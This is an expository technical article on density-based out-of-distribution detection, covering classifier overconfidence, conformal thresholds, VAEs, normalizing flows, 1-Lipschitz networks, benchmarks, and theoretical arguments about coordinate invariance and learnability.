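# Density-based out-of-distribution detection with variational autoencoders, normalizing flows and 1-Lipschitz networks

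## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a density in a learned space

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained machine-learning model comes from the same probability distribution as the model's training data. An input that does is in-distribution (ID), and any other input is out-of-distribution (OOD). A classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of object returns one of its ten labels even for a house number, a chest X-ray or pure static. A detector holds such inputs back for a person or another system to handle. Density-based detection fits a probability density to the training data, usually after a neural network has turned each input into a short vector, and flags inputs where the density is low.

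An input can come from another distribution in two ways. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class absent from the training data, from covariate shift, where the class is familiar but its appearance has changed. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates covariate shift with a drawing of a dog given to a classifier trained only on photographs of dogs. Most research on detection targets semantic shift, on the grounds that a good classifier should handle the drawing. A density fitted to inputs without their labels can decrease under either kind of shift, so it does not distinguish between them.

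### Why a classifier's own confidence is not enough

The detector that needs the least extra computation uses the classifier's own confidence. A neural classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. The largest of these is the classifier's confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed flagging inputs whose confidence is low. This ranked inputs well for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. In about 95% of random pairs, a CIFAR-10 photograph got higher confidence than a photograph from an unrelated collection of scenes. But confidence was a poor estimate of the probability of being correct. A classifier of handwritten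 digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%.

The softmax estimates the probability of each known class given the input, but it does not measure how unusual the input is. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition on a ReLU network's weights, multiplying almost any input by an ever larger factor makes the softmax probability of the leading class tend to 1. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant on each. As the factor grows, the scaled input eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the logits grow linearly with the factor. Rescaling the logits by a constant does not prevent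 this.

Images have bounded pixel values, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but experiments show that a classifier can still be confident on unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Hein and colleagues trained had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test images and 80.0% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Training the network to give low confidence on noise reduced its confidence on SVHN to 26.3%, but left it at 76.4% on CIFAR-100, whose images look like CIFAR-10's but show different classes.

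Later work has partly fixed this problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that provably dominates the others far from the data. But *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) finds that standard models still make a long tail of overconfident predictions on clearly OOD inputs.

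### The recipe: a vector, a density and a threshold

The alternative is to fit a density to the training inputs and refuse to predict wherever it is low, because the classifier probably saw too few examples there to decide reliably. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) traces this idea to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop.

1. Map the input $x$ to a vector $z = \phi(x)$ with an encoder, a learned map into what is known as the representation space. Detectors that work on raw pixels skip this and set $z = x$.
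2. Compute the score $s = -\log p(z)$, where $p$ is a density fitted beforehand to the vectors of the training inputs. A high score means an unfamiliar input.
3. Flag the input if $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) is a typical case. It freezes a trained image classifier, fits a density to the activations of the second-to-last layer without using class labels, and flags images with low density. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) uses distance from the training data in a learned space to discard doubtful predictions, and reports that the remaining predictions are considerably more accurate.

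A one-dimensional example shows all the arithmetic. Suppose the encoder returns a single number, and the numbers for the training inputs have mean 10 and standard deviation 2. The fitted Gaussian is

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(z-10)^2/8}.$$

The density peaks at $z = 10$, where it is about 0.199. A Gaussian puts 95% of its mass within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, here between 6.08 and 13.92. At both ends of that interval, the density is about 0.029 and the score (with natural logarithms) is 3.53. A threshold of 3.53 therefore gives a false-alarm rate, the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged, of 5%. The detector accepts a new input at $z = 11$, which scores 1.74, and flags one at $z = 16$, which scores 6.11.

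The figure of 1.96 assumes Gaussian feature vectors, and real ones are rarely Gaussian. In practice, one scores held-out ID inputs that were not used to train the encoder or fit the density, and sets the threshold at a high quantile of those scores. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an exact rule. For $N$ held-out scores and a tolerated false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil$-th smallest score. With 99 held-out inputs and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 95th smallest. The "+1" counts the new input. If that input is ID, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 gaps around the 99 sorted scores, including the two open ends. Five of those gaps lie above the 95th score, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%.

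This is an instance of conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn any score into a decision with a known error rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) states the guarantee for outlier detection. The guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the density, only that the held-out inputs and a new ID input are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, omits the correction, using the plain quantile and treating the resulting error level as approximate.

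Even with the correction, 5% is an average over all possible held-out sets. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, stress that the real rate varies from set to set and follows a known Beta distribution. With 99 held-out inputs, the standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points, which is large relative to a 5% target. With 10,000, it is about 0.2. They checked the theory by drawing 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 from SVHN's extra images with a target of 10%, and the real rates scattered around 10% much as the formula predicts. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives upper bounds on the real rate that hold with a chosen probability over the draw of the held-out set.

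The choice of quantile controls the rate of false alarms on ID inputs, but not how many OOD inputs get through, because the rule is set without any OOD data. Catching OOD inputs depends entirely on the encoder and the density.

### Coherent densities and novelty scores

A density is coherent if it is nowhere negative and integrates to one over the whole space. Because the total is fixed, a model can raise the density in one place only by lowering it in another, which makes the values at different inputs comparable. Maximum-likelihood training, which raises the density at the training points, also depends on the fixed total, because without it a model could simply raise the density everywhere.

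A density gives a probability only when integrated over a region, so its value at a point can exceed 1. For example, a one-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a peak density of about 4. The usual name for $\log p(x)$ is still "log-likelihood", even when $x$ is unrelated to the training data.

Many detectors use an uncalibrated novelty score that tends to rise as inputs become less familiar. Examples are the distance to the nearest training vector, the energy score (computed from the sum of the exponentiated logits) and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from a centre in units of the data's spread. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats these scores as proxies for density, since a large distance implies a sparsely populated neighbourhood.

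The distinction hardly matters for one detector with one threshold, because applying the same increasing function to the score and the threshold leaves the same inputs flagged. It starts to matter when a detector compares scores from different sources. For example, two classes might have one-dimensional features with standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input two standard deviations from the centre of its class has a Mahalanobis distance of 2 in either class, but its Gaussian density is 0.054 in the narrow class and 0.0054 in the broad one, which spreads the same mass over ten times the length. A detector that pools the classes would therefore treat two such inputs as equally unfamiliar if it used the distance, but would treat the one from the broad class as more unfamiliar if it used the density.

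A coherent density has to keep its total when the coordinates change. If $f$ is an invertible, differentiable map and $z = f(x)$, then

$$p_X(x) = p_Z(f(x))\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

This is the change-of-variables formula. The last factor, the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, is how much $f$ stretches or shrinks volume near $x$. For example, $f(x) = (x-10)/2$ turns the Gaussian above into the standard one, whose peak is 0.399. Since $f$ halves lengths, the density at $x = 10$ is $0.399 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.199$, as before.

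The change-of-variables formula needs an invertible map, and most encoders are not invertible. A classifier that reduces the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to a few hundred features, for example, gives many images the same vector. A density over those features is coherent in the representation space, but it does not convert into a density over images. The inputs a detector flags therefore depend on the space chosen for fitting the density, as *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* emphasises.

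### Three families of network

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder that maps an input to a distribution over short latent codes and a decoder that maps a code back to a distribution over inputs. The density of an input is an average over all codes, $p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$, which is too expensive to compute, so training maximises a lower bound:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

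The expectation is higher when reconstruction is more accurate. The KL term, which measures how far one distribution is from another, penalises code distributions that differ from a fixed prior $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian. A detector can use the VAE's approximate density, its compressed codes or its reconstruction error. Yang and colleagues describe methods that fit a classical density estimator to the codes, which avoids the difficulty these estimators have with high-dimensional data.

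A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible layers that maps the data to a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the exact density, but it requires the determinant of the Jacobian. A common design, the affine coupling layer, makes this determinant easy to compute. The layer splits the vector in two, copies one half unchanged, and uses that half to compute a scale and a shift for each entry of the other. The logarithm of the determinant is then the sum of the log-scales. Because the layers are invertible, the output has as many dimensions as the input, so a flow on images does not reduce their dimension. An exact density also does not guarantee useful scores. Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihood to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images. *FlowGuard* (2026) uses a flow to detect attempts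 to copy an intrusion-detection model by querying it. It flags queries whose likelihood falls below the range of legitimate ones, but notes that the direction of this test has to be calibrated for each model and dataset.

A Lipschitz-constrained network has no density of its own. What it offers is control over distances. The Lipschitz constant of a map $f$ is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y,$$

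that is, the largest factor by which $f$ can increase the distance between two points. The map $f(x) = 3x$ has constant 3. For a linear layer the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, and for a chain of layers it is at most the product of the layers' constants. Dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value (spectral normalization) therefore yields a 1-Lipschitz network, one that never increases distances, as long as the activation functions do not increase them either. ReLU does not.

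An upper bound alone allows a 1-Lipschitz map to send every input to the same point, which makes it useless as an encoder. A bi-Lipschitz map also obeys a lower bound, $\ell\,\|x-y\| \le \|f(x)-f(y)\|$ with $\ell > 0$, which prevents feature collapse, where OOD inputs are mapped onto the same features as ID inputs. The families can also be combined. *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood* (2024) applies relaxed versions of both bounds to a VAE to analyse when its encoder confuses OOD inputs with ID ones and how well its decoder can reconstruct inputs it should reconstruct badly.

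### Metrics and benchmark datasets

Papers in this area often report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random ID input as more familiar than a random OOD input. It does not depend on a threshold, and it is 50% for chance and 100% for perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

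In the Gaussian example, AUROC and FPR95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. Suppose the OOD inputs have the same spread as the ID inputs but a mean of 16, three standard deviations away. AUROC is then about 97%, which seems nearly perfect, but FPR95 is about 15%, meaning the detector accepts roughly one OOD input in seven as ID. If the OOD mean is instead 12, one standard deviation away, AUROC drops to 64% and FPR95 rises to 83%.

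The definition of FPR95 can differ between papers, so reported values are not always comparable. The definition above treats ID inputs as the positive class, but Novello and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

Near-OOD data closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD data barely resemble them. Research on generative models has relied on a few dataset pairs, especially CIFAR-10 against SVHN and FashionMNIST (small grey images of clothing) against MNIST (digits). The standard benchmark for classifiers is OpenOOD. Its first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near-OOD sets as those with only a semantic shift and far-OOD sets as those that also have an obvious change of domain. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark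 to larger datasets and tested about 40 methods. The table gives three of its four benchmarks, with the AUROC of plain softmax confidence as a baseline.

| ID data | Near-OOD data | Far-OOD data | Softmax confidence, AUROC near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 88.0% / 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 80.3% / 77.8% |
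| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 76.0% / 85.2% |

The near/far labels call for some caution. For CIFAR they are based on image content, but on CIFAR-100 softmax confidence does worse on the far-OOD sets, which are supposed to be easier. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for a split by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD sets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. It is therefore unsurprising that detectors do worse on the near group. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses these splits. The ranking of methods also changes between datasets. Distance to the nearest training vectors beats softmax confidence on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10 (90.6% against 88.0%) but does worse on ImageNet-1K (71.1% against 76.0%), and no method in the comparison was best in every case.

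### The main views on how to make it work

Valdenegro-Toro describes density estimation as the best possible detector in theory, but considers OOD detection far from solved. Researchers disagree about why. Some keep the density model on raw inputs and correct the likelihood score, as *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) aims to do. Others model the density of features from a network trained for another task, usually classification. A third group argues that no density can help once the encoder has merged OOD inputs with in-distribution ones, so they constrain the encoder to preserve distances. Still others replace density with a distance that a 1-Lipschitz network can guarantee, as in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023).

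## Whether low density can define an out-of-distribution input

A density fitted to ID data contains no information about where OOD inputs will fall, so flagging low-density inputs as OOD requires an assumption about OOD inputs. The usual assumption is that they are uniformly distributed, in which case a threshold on the ID density is the best possible detector. But a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is generally not uniform in another, and the coordinates of an image or a feature vector are largely conventional.

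### The case for density

In his 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Christopher Bishop studied when a neural network's output can be relied on, using oil flow monitoring in pipelines as the test case. He assumed that novel inputs are uniformly distributed over some region of the input space. The Neyman-Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing then gives the best detector.

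Let $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ be the densities of ID and OOD inputs, and let a detector flag every input in a region $R$. Its false-alarm rate is the ID mass of $R$, and its detection rate is the OOD mass of $R$. The lemma states that, for a given false-alarm rate, the highest detection rate comes from the region

$$R^* = \left\{x : \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > t\right\},$$

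where the value of $t$ fixes the false-alarm rate. One can think of false alarms as a budget. Flagging a small patch of inputs costs its ID mass and buys its OOD mass, so the best plan is to buy the patches with the highest ratio first. The proof takes one line. For any other region $R$ with the same false-alarm rate or a lower one,

$$\int_{R^*} p_{\text{out}} - \int_{R} p_{\text{out}} \;\ge\; t\left(\int_{R^*} p_{\text{in}} - \int_{R} p_{\text{in}}\right) \;\ge\; 0,$$

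because $p_{\text{out}} - t\,p_{\text{in}}$ is positive inside $R^*$ and at most zero outside it.

Under Bishop's assumption that $p_{\text{out}}(x) = c$, the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ exceeds $t$ exactly when $p_{\text{in}}(x) < c/t$, so the best detector flags inputs with low ID density. We don't need to know $c$, because the tolerated false-alarm rate determines the density threshold.

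Suppose, for example, that ID inputs lie between 0 and 1 with density $2x$, which is 0.6 at 0.3 and 1.8 at 0.9. If OOD inputs are uniform on the same interval and make up a tenth of all inputs, Bayes' rule gives a 16% probability that an input at 0.3 is OOD, against 6% at 0.9. A different share of OOD inputs would change both probabilities but not their order.

In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull extend the argument to AUROC, the area under a plot of detection rate against false-alarm rate. The ratio has the highest detection rate at every false-alarm rate, so no other score has a larger area. AUROC depends only on how a score orders the inputs, so when OOD inputs are uniform, any strictly decreasing function of $p_{\text{in}}$ does as well as the ratio. An optimal score can still perform poorly. In the example, the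 best possible AUROC is only 67% because the two distributions overlap so much.

Research on anomaly ranking had reached much the same result without mentioning OOD data. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) judges a score by the volume of the region it must accept to cover a given share of the ID data. A smaller volume is better, and the best scores are increasing functions of the density. *Learning to Rank Anomalies* (Limnios, Noiry and Clémençon, 2021) showed that, for data in a unit cube, minimising the area under the curve of volume against share covered amounts to ranking ID points above uniformly random ones. This is because the volume of a region in the cube is the share of uniform points that land in it. Accepting the smallest region that holds 95% of the data therefore implicitly assumes that OOD inputs are uniformly distributed.

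The argument doesn't need $p_{\text{out}}$ to be exactly uniform. Järve and colleagues derive a weaker condition, that $p_{\text{out}}$ must be constant on each level set of $p_{\text{in}}$ (a set of inputs with the same ID density). The ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ must also fall as the ID density rises. Two Gaussians with the same centre show why this second requirement matters. If ID inputs have standard deviation 1 and OOD inputs have standard deviation 2, the density threshold is optimal and has an AUROC of 70%. If the OOD standard deviation is ½, the OOD density is still constant on every level set, but OOD inputs are concentrated around the ID peak and AUROC drops to 30%.

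Scott and Blanchard (2009) observed in *Novelty detection* that most work on the subject implicitly assumes novelties are uniformly distributed. They criticized this assumption because a density threshold can do arbitrarily badly when novelties are far from uniform and overlap heavily with the ID data. By their account, such a threshold is optimal only in "extremely unlikely scenarios".

### A change of coordinates can reverse the ranking

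Le Lan and Dinh (2021) raised a more basic objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. If we describe each input by $z = f(x)$ instead of $x$, where $f$ is an invertible map, we lose no information, since we can compute $x$ from $z$. But the change-of-variables formula divides the density at each input by the Jacobian factor $\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$, which can vary between inputs.

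In the example with density $2x$, the points $x = 0.9$ and $x = 0.3$ have densities of 1.8 and 0.6. Changing the variable to $z = x^2$, whose derivative is $2x$, makes the density $2x/2x = 1$ everywhere, so the two points tie. With $z = x^4$, the derivative is $4x^3$ and the density is $1/(2x^2)$, which is about 0.62 at $x = 0.9$ and 5.56 at $x = 0.3$. Now 0.9 looks more like an outlier, even though the density model is exact in all three cases. The ranking reverses because the fourth power shrinks intervals near 0.3 to about a ninth of their length and stretches those near 0.9 to almost three times theirs.

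Le Lan and Dinh argue for an invariance principle, under which the result of anomaly detection should not depend on which continuous invertible description $z = f(x)$ of the input $x$ one chooses, given unlimited data and model capacity. The analogy is with classification, where the label belongs to the object and an image is one of many possible records of it. If $c$ is a perfect classifier of $x$, then $c(f^{-1}(z))$ is a perfect classifier of $z$. A poor choice of coordinates can make a classifier harder to train, but enough labelled data will make up for it.

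A choice of coordinates is arguably legitimate prior knowledge, and pretrained features are useful because they are better coordinates than pixels. Le Lan and Dinh accept that representations matter in this way. In density-based detection, however, more data never corrects a bad choice of coordinates. Additional ID samples make the estimate of $p_{\text{in}}$ more accurate in the chosen coordinates, but they provide no evidence that other coordinates would have been better.

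Under weak conditions, an invertible map can make any distribution uniform. In one dimension, this map is the cumulative distribution function, which for the density $2x$ is $x^2$, the map that produced the tie. In several dimensions, the Knothe-Rosenblatt map does the same one coordinate at a time, replacing $x_d$ with its cumulative probability given $x_1, \dots, x_{d-1}$. Every input then has density 1, so a density threshold cannot distinguish between inputs.

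A second construction produces any ranking one likes. Choose a continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number, keep all coordinates but the last, and replace the last by

$$z_D = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p_X(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt.$$

The Jacobian determinant of this map is $p_X(x)/s(x)$. Dividing $p_X(x)$ by it gives $s(x)$, so the density in the new coordinates equals the chosen score at every point. Choosing $s(x) = 1/(2x^2)$ gives the map $z = x^4$ above.

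Typicality tests have the same problem. In high dimensions, nearly all samples from a standard Gaussian lie close to a sphere of radius $\sqrt{D}$, far from the point of highest density. A typicality test therefore flags an input whose log-density is far above or below the average for ID data. It still uses only the log-density, so when the density is 1 everywhere, every input matches the average exactly and passes. To make the test reject ordinary inputs instead, Le Lan and Dinh choose a region $A$ of such inputs and set the density $s$ to 0.1 inside it and 1 outside. If $A$ holds 5% of the ID mass, the average log-density is about −0.12. Inputs outside $A$ have a log-density of 0, close to the average, while those inside have −2.30, so the typicality test and the density threshold both reject $A$.

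Fixing the distribution in advance, as many generative models do when they map data to a standard Gaussian, does not help either. For any two points in two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct an invertible map that preserves the overall distribution but swaps the densities of the two points. They first make the distribution uniform, then rotate a small neighbourhood around the midpoint of the two points. The rotation is half a turn at the points' distance from the midpoint and decreases to zero farther out. This swaps the two points and preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform. Undoing the first step then restores the original distribution. Therefore, even if we know that the features are Gaussian, we cannot tell from this alone which inputs lie near the centre.

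### How large the effect is in practice

These maps are worst cases, and Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely tamper with input features to defeat a detector. Rescaling or standardising the features preserves the density ranking, because a linear map has the same Jacobian determinant everywhere. However, ordinary nonlinear changes of coordinates can change the ranking.

In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) measured how switching an image's pixel values from red-green-blue to hue, saturation and value changes its likelihood. They used bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of input dimensions. Over 20 CIFAR-10 images, the change ranged from 0.18 to 1.76. That spread of 1.58 is larger than the gap of 1.07 between the averages for CIFAR-10 (3.46) and SVHN (2.39) in the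 experiments of Nalisnick and colleagues. Changing the colour format could therefore move some images across a detection threshold.

Particle physicists have run into the same problem. In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) trained normalizing flows on the masses of the two leading jets (sprays of particles) in simulated collider events. Physicists often take the logarithm of these masses first. Kasieczka and colleagues selected the 1% of events with the lowest density, once using the raw masses and once using their logarithms, and the two selections shared only about 20% of their events.

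Le Lan and Dinh also built an example from single pixels. About one pixel in a thousand is white, and nearly all the others are some shade of black. The white pixels fill a cube of volume 1 in colour space and the black ones a cube of volume 1,000, so both have a density of about 0.001. One pixel in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, with a density of 0.0001. A density threshold between these two values flags the grey pixels, which hardly anyone would notice among the black ones, but accepts the white pixels, which stand out.

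Digital images take finitely many values, so one could give each image a probability instead of a density, and invertible relabelling would not change it. One would still have to choose how to divide the world into distinct values, for example how many shades of black to count separately. Le Lan and Dinh consider this more honest because whoever makes the division must choose it openly.

### A ratio of densities, and the background it assumes

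The optimal score in the Neyman-Pearson lemma avoids the objection because it is a ratio of two densities at the same input. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same Jacobian factor, which cancels. In the running example, with a uniform background on the interval from 0 to 1, the ratio of ID to background density is 1.8 at $x = 0.9$ and 0.6 at $x = 0.3$. Under $z = x^4$, the background density becomes $1/(4x^3)$, which is about 0.343 at $x = 0.9$ and 9.26 at $x = 0.3$. The ratios are still $0.617/0.343 = 1.8$ and $5.56/9.26 = 0.6$.

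Thresholding the density in a representation is the same as comparing the ID data with a background of OOD inputs spread evenly over that representation, so the choice of representation also determines the background. This follows from the change-of-variables formula, which gives the density in $z = f(x)$ as the density in $x$ divided by the Jacobian factor. If $f$ maps onto a region of volume 1, this factor integrates to one over $x$ and is the density in $x$ of inputs that are uniform in $z$.

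| Coordinate | Implicit background in $x$ | Score at $x = 0.9$ | Score at $x = 0.3$ | Less familiar point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z = x$ | $1$ | 1.8 / 1 = 1.8 | 0.6 / 1 = 0.6 | 0.3 |
| $z = x^2$ | $2x$ | 1.8 / 1.8 = 1 | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 | neither |
| $z = x^4$ | $4x^3$ | 1.8 / 2.92 = 0.62 | 0.6 / 0.108 = 5.56 | 0.9 |

This interpretation explains the reversal, because each detector assumes a different background distribution. The detector that uses $x^4$ is the best available if OOD inputs have density $4x^3$, with an AUROC of 67% compared with 33% for the detector that uses $x$. If OOD inputs are uniform in $x$, the two figures are swapped. The uniformizing map fails because it takes the ID distribution itself as the background, and no score can separate two identical distributions.

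For raw pixels, the implicit background distribution produces static, images in which every pixel is random and independent of the others. A density threshold on pixels is therefore an ideal detector of static, but Bishop's argument does not extend to photographs of house numbers.

Järve and colleagues conjecture that some transformation of the space always makes OOD data uniform, and leave the proof to future work. If the OOD density is strictly positive on a convex region, the Knothe-Rosenblatt map of the OOD distribution is such a transformation. But constructing the map requires full knowledge of the OOD distribution, and anyone with that knowledge could compute the ratio directly. The practical question is whether a representation learned for another purpose makes OOD data approximately uniform. Their experiments with a diffusion model on classifier features are relevant to this question.

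Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, conclude that the likelihood ratio is the principled method and that researchers are wrong to treat it as a fix for a faulty density score. The ratio still requires a background distribution, and a careless choice brings back the density score's dependence on coordinates. Dauncey and colleagues give the example of a background model trained on images in which some pixels are replaced with uniform random values. The noise is uniform in pixel coordinates, so the result depends on the choice of those coordinates.

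Unlabelled data can supply the background without any guesswork. Suppose a deployed system has collected a batch of inputs, of which an unknown share $\pi$ are OOD. Scott and Blanchard note that the density of the batch, divided by the ID density, is

$$\frac{p_{\text{batch}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

This is an increasing function of the ideal ratio, so a classifier trained to tell the batch from clean ID data learns the optimal ranking whatever the OOD distribution is. The method gets harder as $\pi$ shrinks, because its error bound grows in proportion to $1/\pi$. At $\pi = 0$ the two samples have the same distribution and the classifier's decisions could be arbitrary. Scott and Blanchard therefore mix a few uniform points into the batch, so that the method reduces to a density threshold when there are no real novelties.

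Kasieczka and colleagues compared a classifier of this type with a flow on two-dimensional Gaussian data, with anomalies shifted by one standard deviation in each dimension. The flow did reasonably well in the original coordinates. It failed when they replaced each coordinate with its cumulative probability, and under a hyperbolic-tangent map it systematically rejected the background and accepted the anomalies as normal. The classifier, which was trained on a batch with 10% anomalies, performed equally well in all three coordinate systems.

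Another invariant score needs no background. Dauncey and colleagues prove that the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters does not depend on the input coordinates. Changing coordinates adds a Jacobian term to the log-likelihood, but that term does not involve the parameters, so differentiating with respect to them removes it. They use the size of the log-likelihood gradient in each layer as features for detection. They caution that the network's design can still introduce assumptions about which inputs are close together.

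### When the two distributions never overlap

The choice of coordinates doesn't matter if no OOD input could have come from the ID distribution. The true ID density at every OOD input is then zero, and dividing by the Jacobian factor from a change of coordinates leaves it at zero. A perfect density model would therefore detect every OOD input in any coordinates. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, take this view of image datasets and attribute the observed failures to badly estimated densities.

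Le Lan and Dinh answer that the slightest Gaussian noise makes both the in-distribution (ID) and OOD densities positive everywhere, so we should not assume a clean separation. This argument is logically correct but weaker than it seems, because with slight noise the ID density at a distant input is extremely small, and only a map with an equally extreme Jacobian could raise it above the density at ordinary inputs. Their objection is strongest for near-OOD data, where densities differ by moderate factors, and for fitted models, whose densities away from the training data may be very inaccurate.

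In practice, we have only a finite sample from the region that ID inputs occupy. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that without assumptions about which OOD distributions are relevant, no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance. Every detector fails on some OOD distribution, because if the OOD data follow the ID distribution restricted to the inputs that the detector accepts, it will detect none of them.

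### What one can learn from ID data alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, worked out which assumptions would be enough. In their framework a domain consists of an ID distribution, an OOD distribution and the share $\alpha$ of test inputs that are OOD. The risk of a decision rule $h$ is its expected loss,

$$R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h).$$

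OOD detection is learnable on a set of domains if some algorithm can take $n$ ID samples and return a rule whose risk, averaged over draws of those samples, is within $\epsilon(n)$ of the lowest risk of any available rule. The same $\epsilon(n)$ must hold for every domain in the set and must shrink to zero as $n$ grows.

When the set allows every value of $\alpha$ below 1, learnability requires what Fang and colleagues call the linear condition,

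$$\inf_h R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h).$$

That is, there must be rules that come arbitrarily close to the best performance on ID and OOD inputs at the same time. ID samples contain no information about $\alpha$, so the algorithm has to return the same rule whatever $\alpha$ is. The risk of a fixed rule is a straight line in $\alpha$. If the best rule changes with $\alpha$, the lowest achievable risk is a curve or a bent line, so no fixed rule can match it at every $\alpha$.

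The condition fails when ID and OOD inputs overlap. In the example with ID density $2x$ and uniform OOD inputs, count each wrong decision as a loss of 1. The right-hand side is zero because accepting everything makes no errors on ID inputs and flagging everything makes none on OOD inputs. But with equal shares of each, the best single rule flags inputs below 0.5 and is wrong 37.5% of the time. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is not learnable on the set of all domains, for any collection of rules that can both accept and flag inputs.

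Even if the ID and OOD distributions never share an input, detection is not learnable under three mild conditions: the detection rules have finite VC dimension (a standard measure of a model class's capacity, finite for ordinary neural networks), every input is flagged as OOD by at least one rule, and there is no limit to how many inputs a rule may accept. This is because a finite sample leaves gaps, and the same gap may belong to the ID data in one domain and to the OOD data in another.

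When in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap, fully connected networks can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the result is of little practical use for them. A detector that flags every input it has not seen would eventually succeed, though in the worst case it would need about as many samples as there are possible inputs, which is around $10^{7398}$ for images of CIFAR-10's size.

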